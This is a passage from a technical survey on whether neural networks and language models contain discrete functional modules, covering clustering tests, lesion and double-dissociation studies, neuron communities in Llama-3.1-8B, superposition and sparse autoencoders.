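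The resulting heat map, with strong responses along the diagonal, is weak evidence of natural modules because the algorithm forms the groups to produce that pattern. A better test uses the average activity of each module to predict the category of a new text, such as mathematics or translation. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, a linear classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for groups from k-means, the best of the five standard methods. Both the modules and groups found in simpler ways contain useful information about the topic. A comparison with random groups of neurons would have been informative, because random subsets of units worked well in the image networks of Nanda and colleagues.

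Yu and colleagues set the number of modules, K, to 5, 10, 15 or 20 and interpreted each module from summaries of the texts that activated it most. With 10 modules, one covered algorithmic programming, while with 20 there were separate modules for debugging and for software and system programming. They see this as a hierarchy of functions, which it may be, but dividing varied texts more finely usually gives narrower topics whether or not the model has natural boundaries. The method also assigns each neuron to exactly one module, so it captures only the neuron's main function. Yu and colleagues suggest analysing the activations afterwards to find other modules the neuron takes part in.

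### Matching units between networks

Groups or individual units that reflect the task, rather than chance in one training run, should reappear when the network is trained again. *Convergent Learning* tested this with four image networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. Each classified about 59% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The study matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated most strongly with it across the same images.

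If a code is local, each important feature has its own unit in every network, so units should match one to one between networks. If the code is fully distributed, the units are arbitrary mixtures of features, so predicting one should require a weighted sum of many units from the other network. If the code is only slightly distributed, a few units should be enough.

Many units in the first layer had close counterparts, but 17% had none with a correlation above 0.5. This share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Using mutual information instead of correlation gave similar matches in the layers checked.

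The next test predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units out of 256 predicted almost as well as all of them (an error of 0.392 compared with 0.372). In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units out of 96 gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. The study based its conclusion that these networks mix local and slightly distributed codes on these two layers. In the deeper layers, even predictions from all the units were poor, and the researchers could not explain why, so the type of code there is still unknown.

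One-to-one matches are weaker evidence of a local code than they seem. If two networks learned the bit code (b), each unit would perfectly match a unit in the other network, even though the code is distributed with respect to the eight inputs. A match indicates that training reliably produces a particular unit, but it doesn't measure how many things that unit helps to represent.

Some units in the two networks matched only as groups. The researchers combined the correlations within and between the networks into one matrix and used it to cluster the units from both. One cluster contained four units from the first network and three from the second, and all seven responded to green objects. One-to-one matching would have to pair one of the four with an unrelated unit. The seven units look more like repeated versions of one feature than like two modules whose units do different jobs.

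*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) made a similar comparison using dimensions of activity instead of units. Across 19 networks with different designs, most dimensions were specific to one network, but a minority recurred in many. Comparing dimensions is useful because a rotation of the activity can hide groups from methods that use only individual units.

### Why clustering always returns clusters

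A clustering program set to find three groups will return three, even if the units have no natural boundaries between them. Suppose 12 units respond to the direction of a moving object, with preferred directions spaced 30° apart around a circle. Each unit's activity follows the cosine of the angle between the movement and its preferred direction, so the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their preferred directions.

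The circle has no gaps that would divide its units into groups. Cutting it into three arcs of four units still gives an average correlation of 0.60 within groups and −0.35 between them, and the correlation matrix has three clear blocks that will reappear on new examples. But the cuts could start at any of four equally good places, and shifting them by two units gives a grouping whose adjusted Rand index with the original is only 0.08.

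The choice of algorithm can matter just as much when real data have some structure. Because results vary with the assumptions of the analysis, Lowe and Schall (2018), in *Functional Categories of Visuomotor Neurons in Macaque Frontal Eye Field*, combined many analyses of the same neurons and kept the groups that were robust across them. They found ten categories, where researchers traditionally recognize three. Combining methods makes the result less arbitrary but does not rule out a continuum, since several methods may divide one in similar places.

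### The nearest-neighbour angle test

In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) designed tests to distinguish groups of neurons from a continuum. Neurons in the rat posterior parietal cortex take part in many behaviours, and they wanted to know whether each behaviour relies on its own type of neuron. They concluded that the neurons form a single population without categories.

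One test in this line of work, PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity), measures whether neurons have closer neighbours than they would by chance. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2019) applied it to 2,380 neurons as follows:

1. Record each neuron's average activity over time in nine types of trial.
2. Use principal components to reduce this profile to eight numbers, which define an arrow in eight-dimensional space.
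3. Find the k neurons whose arrows point in the most similar directions, and average the angles to them.
4. Take the median of these averages over all neurons.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on 10,000 sets of random arrows.

The index compares the two medians:

PAIRS = (θ_random − θ_data) / θ_random

The index is 0 if the neurons are no more clustered than random arrows and approaches 1 if they form very tight groups. In the orbitofrontal cortex, it was between 0.67 and 0.70 for every k from 2 to 39, so the angles between neighbours were about a third as large as in the random data. This agreed with the study's other evidence for categories.

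The evenly spaced circle of 12 units correctly fails the test. Each unit's nearest neighbour is 30° away, compared with a typical 11° for 12 random directions, so the units are less clustered than expected by chance.

The original comparison has a weakness, because the random arrows vary equally in all directions and neural responses rarely do. For example, if a continuous cloud of arrows in two dimensions varies ten times as much along one axis as along the other, half of the arrows will lie within 6° of the long axis. Most arrows will then have very close neighbours even though there are no groups. This could explain some of the high index in the orbitofrontal cortex.

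The elliptical version, ePAIRS, corrects for this by drawing the random arrows from a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance as the data. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) applies it to the prefrontal and parietal cortex, using each neuron's three nearest neighbours. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* applies it to mouse frontal cortex and keeps 26 components, which capture 98% of the variance over time.

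A positive result does not prove that discrete types exist, because a continuum can also differ from a bell-shaped distribution. For instance, task-variance profiles are never negative and always have a maximum of 1, so no bell-shaped distribution can match them. A better comparison for these profiles would be artificial data with the same limits but no groups. With thousands of units, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the index matters more than its p-value.

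### Stability and the evidence from brains

Real groups should also reappear when researchers repeat the whole analysis. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how biological neurons respond to images and films. Each neuron's profile was the set of weights the network used to predict its responses. An extra term in the training loss pulled these profiles towards a chosen number of cluster centres. They trained each network from three random starting points and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how closely the resulting groupings agreed.

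The method was first tried on the marmoset retina, where anatomy and physiology have established discrete cell types. The index was 0.96, and the groups agreed closely with the known types, including one with only five labelled cells. The method can therefore find real groups of very unequal size.

The result was different in the primary visual cortex of mice. Nellen and colleagues tried 5 to 60 groups and expected the index to peak at the true number if discrete types existed. The extra term roughly doubled the index, but the index had no clear peak. They concluded that these neurons probably form a continuum, with some local structure. This is good evidence about how the neurons respond to images, though types defined by genes or cell shape might still exist.

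As the researchers increased the strength of the extra term, plots of the neurons showed clearer clusters. Beyond a certain strength, however, the groups became no more consistent and the network predicted the neurons' responses less accurately. The training was then creating visible clusters by erasing real differences between neurons.

Clusters must be stable to count as discrete groups, but stability does not prove that the groups are discrete. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups will split a long, continuous cloud of data points near the middle every time. Running the same analysis on random data with the same covariance would reveal this, because the artificial groups would be just as stable.

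The evidence from brains supports discrete functional types in the retina and perhaps in the orbitofrontal cortex, but not in the mouse visual cortex or the rat parietal cortex. The studies used different tests, which may explain some of the disagreement. There is even less reason to assume discrete types in artificial networks, because a standard layer has no process like the development of distinct cell types.

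### Copies and modules

A group can be discrete, stable and present on new examples even if its units are only copies of each other. In the duplicate code (c), clustering by correlation finds three perfect groups, but each is a pair of identical units that do not divide any work between them.

Correlation clustering can also make the reverse error and scatter the members of a module, because units that each do a different part of a job may be only weakly correlated. The three units of the bit code (b) would form such a module if a later layer used them only to work out whether the label has an odd number of 1s. That job needs all three units, although no two of them are correlated. Clustering by response therefore finds similar units most easily, and testing whether those units have a task of their own requires an intervention, such as silencing the whole group.

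## Do the subgroups do separate work?

If two subgroups do separate work, silencing one should hurt performance on one task but largely spare another. This test comes from studies of patients with brain damage, where researchers have long disputed how to interpret it.

### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

A group of units is necessary for a task if the network fails at the task when the group is silent, and sufficient if the network still succeeds when only that group is active. A group can have one property without the other. In the duplicate code (c), C1 is sufficient for an ideal reader to recover the first bit, but it is not necessary because C2 carries the same bit. In the bit code (b), each unit is necessary to tell whether the label has an odd number of 1s, but no single unit is sufficient.

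If silencing group 1 harms task A but spares task B, task A may simply be harder, so that any damage would harm it first. In a double dissociation, silencing a second group harms task B but spares task A, which rules out this explanation.

Units can look specialized without producing a double dissociation. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of the units specialized in one of the two tasks, judged by how much their activity varied in each. Silencing each set of specialists gave a double dissociation, with a score of 0.59 on an index where 0 means none. With tanh, a function that levels off at both ends, 30%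 of the units still counted as specialists, but silencing them damaged the other task so much that the index was 0.00.

A double dissociation can also appear without separate modules. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to turn written words into meanings. The network processed all words through the same feed-forward and recurrent connections, but concrete words had more features of meaning and benefited more from the recurrent connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired performance on concrete words.

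*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* raises a statistical objection. It reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, where they were the two tails of a bell curve. Among enough random lesions, a few will happen to harm task A most and a few will harm task B most. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation is not generally a reliable guide to cognitive structure, so each case needs other evidence.

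Comparing a group with random groups addresses the statistical objection. The random groups must be the same size and come from the same layers, because losing 50 units usually does more harm than losing five, and some layers matter more than others. If removing the group does more damage than removing any of 19 such random groups, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 20. This control doesn't rule out cases like Plaut's example, in which each set of connections really mattered more for one kind of word but wasn't reserved for it.

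### Clustered groups against random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues made this comparison in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They clustered the units of image classifiers, either by the weights between them or by the correlations between their activations, and compared each group with 19 random groups from the same layer. A group was "important" if silencing it lowered accuracy more than silencing random groups did. It was "coherent" if its units seemed to serve the same function. One test of coherence checked whether the loss of accuracy was concentrated in particular classes. Another generated an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible, since one image can strongly activate many units only if they respond to related features.

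In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the statistic for unusually important groups was above its chance value, sometimes only slightly. But in 13 of the 20, removing the average group did less damage than removing random groups. The clustering had found some crucial groups and many that the network could easily lose.

The groups responded to shared visual features but did not correspond to classes. A single image excited them more than it excited random groups in 16 of the 20 combinations, and silencing them tended to spread the damage across classes more evenly than silencing random groups did. In one illustration, networks saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum. Almost all the groups in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the picture.

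Copies of a unit would also form coherent groups, and silencing all of them at once could do a lot of damage. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think copies are not the whole explanation. First, clustering by activity should find copies more easily than clustering by weights, but the activity-based groups were not reliably more important or coherent. This is reasonable evidence, though copies also have similar weights, and in the CIFAR-10 networks the activity-based groups were clearly more coherent.

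The second reason comes from CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should contain fewer copies. Hod and colleagues report that these networks often scored higher for importance and coherence. But their tables give identical numbers for these networks in the silencing tests and the image tests, so at least one set must be a mistake. The small error margins resemble those of the image tests. If the numbers belong there, three of the four clustering methods found less coherent groups in these networks, which would count against the argument.

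### Sparsity and specialized weights

Training can also encourage specialization. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* tested this in its networks with five arithmetic tasks by silencing each weight in turn and measuring how much each task's output changed. For each task, the researchers then kept roughly the most influential quarter of the weights in each layer and silenced the rest. The network kept much of its accuracy on that task but became less accurate on the others.

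The fall is weaker evidence of separate modules than it seems. Each task has its own output units, and a weight that leads to one task's outputs cannot affect another's. Keeping only the weights that matter for addition therefore disconnects the multiplication outputs, however the hidden layers are organized.

The weights between hidden layers provide better evidence. The study scores them from 0, if every important weight affects all five tasks equally, to 1, if each affects only one. After 5,000 passes through the data, the median score for the deepest of these layers was 0.28 without a penalty on the weights and 0.88 with a fairly strong penalty on their absolute size, which pushes many of them to zero. The first layer remained much less specialized. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which mostly just shrinks them, gave larger and less specialized sets.

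The researchers also recombined the sets without retraining. For one of the five tasks, computing a(a + b), they passed the output of the addition weights to the multiplication weights. This recovered the calculation, and with stronger penalties the combination did at least as well as the full network. This is good evidence that the sets carry out reusable operations. But the sets are made up of weights, and two sets can use the same units, so the result doesn't establish functional subgroups of units.

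Separate connections do not guarantee separate functions either. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how separate the connections were in simple networks and found that functions separated only when the connections were extremely separate.

### Double dissociations in language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks from four domains. For each task, they used pairs of prompts that differ slightly but need different answers, such as "the key" and "the keys" before a verb. They estimated how much each unit in the feed-forward layers influenced the answer and selected the top 0.1%, between 1,311 and 2,523 units per model.

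They then changed those units while the model worked on a different task. They replaced each unit's activation with the one it would have had on the other prompt of the pair, rather than with zero. Zero can lie outside a unit's normal range and cause damage unrelated to its function. In this study, though, replacing activations with zeros or averages gave similar results.

| Domain of the selected units | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
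|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The groups in each model are about the same size, so each domain's units serve as a control for the others. This is strong evidence that the groups do separate work, although some tasks within a domain share a prompt format, which could explain part of the effect. GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

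On average, the groups for two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of their combined units, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains, so the domains are not fixed blocks of units.

Two studies that tried to imitate aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, found less clear divisions. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), targeted lesions did more harm than random lesions of the same size. But the effects of lesions meant to produce two different types of aphasia overlapped in an ordinary model, and were easier to tell apart in a mixture-of-experts model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal made a model's answers resemble a given type of aphasia. Of the 18 sets of heads it compared, each found with either a Cinderella task or a sandwich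 task, only one had the intended effect on both tasks. A group that seems to serve a general function may therefore serve only the task used to find it.

### Searching for groups without choosing the tasks

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for units that repeatedly contributed to the same predictions, without choosing tasks in advance. To do this, they ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 14,336 units in each feed-forward layer, on about ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts.

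The first step is attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributed to the model's most likely next token. A unit's score is

score = |activation × change in log probability per unit of activation|

For example, a unit with an activation of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.3 scores 0.6. A unit with an activation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.01 scores 0.1, because the prediction barely depends on it. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring units in each of the first 30 layers. As a check, they applied the method to arithmetic prompts, where earlier work had already identified the relevant units in one layer. The 40 highest-scoring units in that layer included 17 of the 28 known units for addition and 14 of the 15 for calculations with weekdays.

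The second step builds a co-occurrence graph, which links units that appear in the top five on the same prompts. Raw counts would mostly link popular units, so Shilov and colleagues measured the strength of a link by how many standard deviations the number of joint appearances was above chance. They kept only links of at least 8 standard deviations and five joint appearances. For example, suppose that, out of a million prompts, two popular units each make the list on 100,000. By chance, they would appear together about 10,000 times, so 10,050 joint appearances are only about half a standard deviation above chance. Two rare units that each make the list on 1,000 prompts would appear together about once by chance, so 51 joint appearances are about 50 standard deviations above chance.

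An algorithm then divided the graph into groups with strong internal links, at six levels of detail. Shilov and colleagues kept groups of up to 128 units. They set aside 17 "always on" units, which appeared on the list for more than 20% of prompts.

Finally, they tested the groups on another ten million prompts. They measured each change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. If the model is certain of one word and an intervention halves that word's probability, the divergence is 0.69. A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same layers:

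1. Silencing the group raises the divergence to at least 0.7, so the group is necessary.
2. Silencing all the feed-forward units in those layers, except the always-on ones, also raises it to at least 0.7.
3. Silencing all of them except the group and the always-on units keeps it at 0.2 or less, so the group is sufficient.

The second test checks that the layers matter for the prompt. If they didn't, even an irrelevant group would pass the third test.

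On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. Coverage was 8.7% when a single group had to explain at least four layers together and 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 units covered 6.7% of prompts. A group explains layers here only in the sense that it accounts for their contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual.

For the random baseline, Shilov and colleagues used a smaller run with a million prompts and shuffled units between groups within each layer, keeping group sizes the same. The shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the original groups. This baseline is well above zero, probably because the shuffled groups still consist of influential units and a prompt counts as explained if any one of many groups passes. Most, but not all, of the coverage therefore depends on which units are grouped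 together.

The groups covered many kinds of prediction. One with eight units helped with addition, and one with two units made the word "fraction" less likely. A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by function and labelled 42.3% of them as completing common phrases. Only 2.9% concerned grammar, but these covered 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate.

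### Six units that choose a word after "an"

One group helps the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". It has six units, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without the six units it predicts "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen regardless of whether the group had passed on them. Silencing the six units gave a median divergence of 4.99, while silencing six random units usually changed almost nothing. Keeping the six units and four always-on units, and silencing the rest of the 86,016 units in those layers, gave a median of only 0.053. This is strong evidence that the group is necessary and sufficient within its layers on most such prompts.

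Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six units on 100 prompts that the full group explained, to see how the units contribute. The other units in the six layers were already silent, except for the always-on ones.

| Units still active | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
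| Only layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The unit in layer 14 is the strongest and performs most of the group's function alone. The group still works almost as well without it, because the units in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the units contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

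This is redundancy in the sense of replaceability. Correlations within a layer could not reveal it because the six units are all in different layers. Even a layer whose units are weakly correlated could contain a unit whose function other layers can take over.

### What single-unit ablation misses

Silencing any one of the six units adds at most about 0.01 to the divergence, so testing them one at a time would make them all look unimportant. If the effects added up, silencing the units in layers 5 and 14 together would leave the divergence at around 0.08. The actual value is 0.65, and silencing the unit in layer 12 as well raises it to 2.20.

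A group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, such as "Delta" in a text about malware disguised as Delta.exe, behaves very differently. The group has seven units in four layers, but losing a single unit in layer 23 raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so ablating units one at a time would be enough to find it. If the model had been certain of the right word, a divergence of 7.37 would mean the word's probability had dropped to less than 0.1%.

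The two groups are similar in size and both pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency, so neither size nor these tests can show how much redundancy a group contains. Measuring redundancy requires removing subsets of the group. Searching the whole model for such subsets is impractical, because its feed-forward layers contain about 459,000 units, which form about 105 billion pairs. Attribution narrows the search to a small group whose subsets researchers can test exhaustively.

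### The unexplained prompts

The method found no qualifying group for about 90% of prompts, but the model may not use a widely distributed code for all of them. Some behaviours may have been too rare in the data for the graph to link their units. Attribution can also miss units because it estimates the effect of a small change in one unit, and that effect may be close to zero if other units can compensate.

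The search may also miss other groups. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token of each prompt, so they would miss a group that reads a number at one position and adds it at another. The algorithm also puts each unit in only one group at each level of detail, which can separate units that work together if one of them has several jobs.

The unexplained prompts are not evidence of undiscovered small groups either, because a prediction could depend on small contributions from thousands of units. In that case, no group of 128 would be sufficient, however good the search was.

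## Does the answer change when the code is described by directions instead of units?

Researchers compute correlations, sparseness scores and clusters from individual units, but they can also describe a layer's activity along directions, each a weighted combination of units. Switching from units to an equal number of linearly independent directions loses no information, but it can create or remove correlations, or make a sparse code look dense.

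### The same activity on different axes

Suppose a layer carries two independent signals, or sources: s₁ with a variance of 4 and s₂ with a variance of 1. Its two units carry their normalised sum and difference:

u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Each unit has a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The units therefore have a correlation of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, although the sources are uncorrelated. The two descriptions differ only by a 45° rotation of the axes and a flip of one axis, so the covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 in both. If the sources had equal variances, the units would also be uncorrelated, even though each would still mix both sources.

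Sparseness also depends on the axes used to measure it. If two independent sources are each active on 10% of examples, both are inactive on 81% of them, so a unit that mixes the two is active on about 19%. With ten such sources mixed into ten units, each unit is active on 65% of examples.

The local code (a) is an extreme case because rotating its axes turns it into a distributed code. The rotated layer consists of the seven parity units, scaled to take the values ±1/√8, and an eighth unit that is always 1/√8. All eight units are nonzero for every input, and each parity unit takes each of its two values for four inputs. The rotation removes the local code's correlations of −1/7 but leaves the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions, at 7.

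| Measurement | After a rotation | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| What an unrestricted linear probe can read | same | same |
| Total information in the layer | same | same |
| Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | same | can change |
| Distances between the responses to different examples | same | can change |
| Pairwise correlations | can change | can change |
| Sparseness of rows and columns | can change | can change |
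| Clusters of units | can change | can change |
| Effect of silencing one unit | can change | can change |

An unrestricted probe can use every unit, with weights of any size, so its result doesn't depend on the axes, but the result of a probe limited to a few units does. The participation ratio also depends on the axes when it is computed from the correlation matrix. In the example with two sources, the correlation matrix gives 1.47 for the units and 2 for the sources, whereas the covariance matrix gives 1.47 for both.

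Every layer's activations are uncorrelated along at least one set of axes, their principal components. Weak correlations between units are therefore informative only if we have a reason to prefer the units to other axes.

### More features than units

A rotation gives exactly as many directions as there are units, but a network may use more. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up some activity from others, which researchers call interference.

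Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They made up lists of feature values, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. They then trained small networks to pass each list x through a narrower hidden layer h and rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In one experiment, the input had 20 features and the hidden layer had five units. When the features were always active, the network kept the most important ones on separate directions and dropped the rest. When most features were usually zero, it kept more of them by letting their directions overlap, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions. Networks without the final ReLU never overlapped features this way. These networks are tiny and their features are artificial, and Elhage and colleagues are unsure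 how much of this carries over to real networks.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through a simple example of two features represented by opposite directions. Each feature has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single hidden unit carries the first minus the second. The unit is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. Errors occur only when both are active, because the unit's value is then 0. A decoder with a ReLU explains 89% of each feature's variance if p is 10%, and 99% if p is 1%. A purely linear decoder explains only 50%, however rare the features are. A feature can therefore be present even if a linear decoder estimates its value poorly.

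The same principle allows a dense layer to represent sparse features. For example, a layer of 1,000 units might represent 10,000 independent features, each active on 0.1% of examples with a strength of 1 and each with its own random direction across all the units. About ten features are active at a time, yet each unit is nonzero on more than 99.99% of examples. Along any one feature's direction, that feature contributes 1 when active, while the others together usually add or subtract around 0.1, so a threshold of one half nearly always shows correctly whether the feature is active. Linear estimates without a threshold explain at most 10% of the features' variance on average, because 1,000 dimensions cannot reproduce 10,000 independent values.

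This layer has a distributed code, but its units typically correlate at only about 0.01. With 1,000 examples, chance correlations would make it look the same as a large local code by this measure.

This compression has limits. Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, can carry three features perfectly if only one is active at a time. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that case from one where no feature is active. The width a layer needs also depends on the decoder. According to results that Shi and colleagues review, if k features can be active at once, a single linear map that reads all of them accurately needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the few active features needs a width proportional to k, apart from logarithmic factors.

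### Why a mixed unit does not prove superposition

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one unit in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition is one of several arrangements that would explain such a unit.

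A rotation is the simplest case in which the answer changes. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features. The features don't outnumber the dimensions or interfere with each other, and rotating the axes to line up with them gives one feature per axis.

Chance at the start of training can also put several features on one unit. Shi and colleagues describe research by Lecomte and others in which this happened even though the networks had enough units for each feature to have its own. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same unit for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparseness then kept them there.

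Bricken and colleagues give a third reason, which is that a mixed unit predicts better. Suppose a network has one on-off unit and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with a different correct word. If the unit fires in only one situation, the network can give the correct word full probability there but must split its probability among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit fires in two situations, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the mixed unit. The team also trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the units still did not have clean meanings.

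A unit may also respond to a single property that the researchers have not recognised. For example, someone who had never heard of entropy would think that a unit tracking it responded to an odd combination of heating and the mixing of gases.

Evidence of superposition has to concern directions. The definition Shi and colleagues adopt requires that feature directions overlap and that one decoder recover every feature to a stated accuracy. To show that a layer carries more features than it has dimensions, researchers must also count the recoverable features. A list of what each unit responds to doesn't give the angles between feature directions or the number of recoverable features.

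### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

In a trained network, nobody knows the feature directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to find them from recorded activations. It approximates each row x of the activation matrix as a baseline plus a weighted sum of a few directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K

The directions d₁ to d_K form the dictionary, which stays the same for all examples. For each example, the autoencoder calculates the feature activations f₁ to f_K with a layer of weights and a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most of the activations to zero. K is usually larger than the number of units.

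Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a transformer with one feed-forward layer of 512 units. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activation vectors, then examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They found many features that were easier to interpret than the units and some that no single unit matched.

A related tool, the transcoder, also uses a large dictionary of sparse features, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore imitates the layer's computation as well as representing its contents.

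Sparse features in an autoencoder do not show that the network itself uses a sparse code, because the training penalty favors sparsity. Interpretability scores can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Why an activation function makes unit axes special

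In a purely linear part of a network, no axes are special, because rotating the activity and applying the opposite rotation to the next weights leaves the outputs unchanged. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, where there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

An activation function limits this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. ReLU turns the totals (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first switch to the sum and difference axes, the totals become (0, √2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and switching back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on which axes we use when we apply the function. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that with ReLU, GELU or SiLU, the only freedom left is to reorder the units and, for ReLU, to rescale them.

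*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes small networks that apply the activation function along axes other than the units' own. After training, activity in a digit classifier with 24 units lined up with those axes rather than with the units. This is good evidence that alignment with units comes from the choice of activation function. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) points out that that study did not include functions that treat all directions alike, so it could not establish whether such functions would also produce separate clusters of activity.

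A special set of axes makes features more likely to align with units but does not guarantee it, and only some parts of a transformer have such axes. In the feed-forward (MLP) layers, the activation function acts on each unit of the wide hidden layer separately, so correlations and sparseness measured there refer to meaningful axes. The layer's output is a weighted sum of those activations, which is added to a running total called the residual stream. No function acts on individual coordinates of the residual stream in the same way, so measurements of single coordinates there are harder to justify.

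### The dispute over units

Many researchers have concluded that units are the wrong basis for understanding a network. Bricken and colleagues argue this for language models, and *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested it with people. In three online experiments, 481 participants saw images that strongly activated either a unit or a dictionary direction in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants recognised the common pattern, and picked it out in new images, more reliably for the dictionary directions, and this advantage grew in deeper layers. The results are direct evidence about what people can interpret, but the experiments did not test which basis the network uses in its own calculations.

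In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which units Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked units by their estimated influence on the choice and took the top k as a circuit. A circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb when all other units are fixed at their average activations, and complete if that preference disappears when only the circuit's units are fixed this way.

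About 200 units in the MLP layers formed an almost perfectly faithful and complete circuit. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller for the same quality. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders because they used the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs as "neurons", which required circuits about 100 times larger than those built from the hidden activations. They also used a less accurate method to estimate influence, which slightly disadvantaged the units.

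Small groups of units also had recognisable roles. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the team picked out 23 units and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single unit in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital.

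These findings contradict those of Colin and colleagues less than they seem to. A unit that responds to both citations and Korean text can belong to a small, faithful circuit for either one if the test examples contain only one of them. The verb task uses four sets of template sentences, so there was little opportunity for a unit's other meanings to interfere.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They compared every feature in 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with every unit, treating a unit's positive and negative activations separately. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same unit, where 1 means identical directions.

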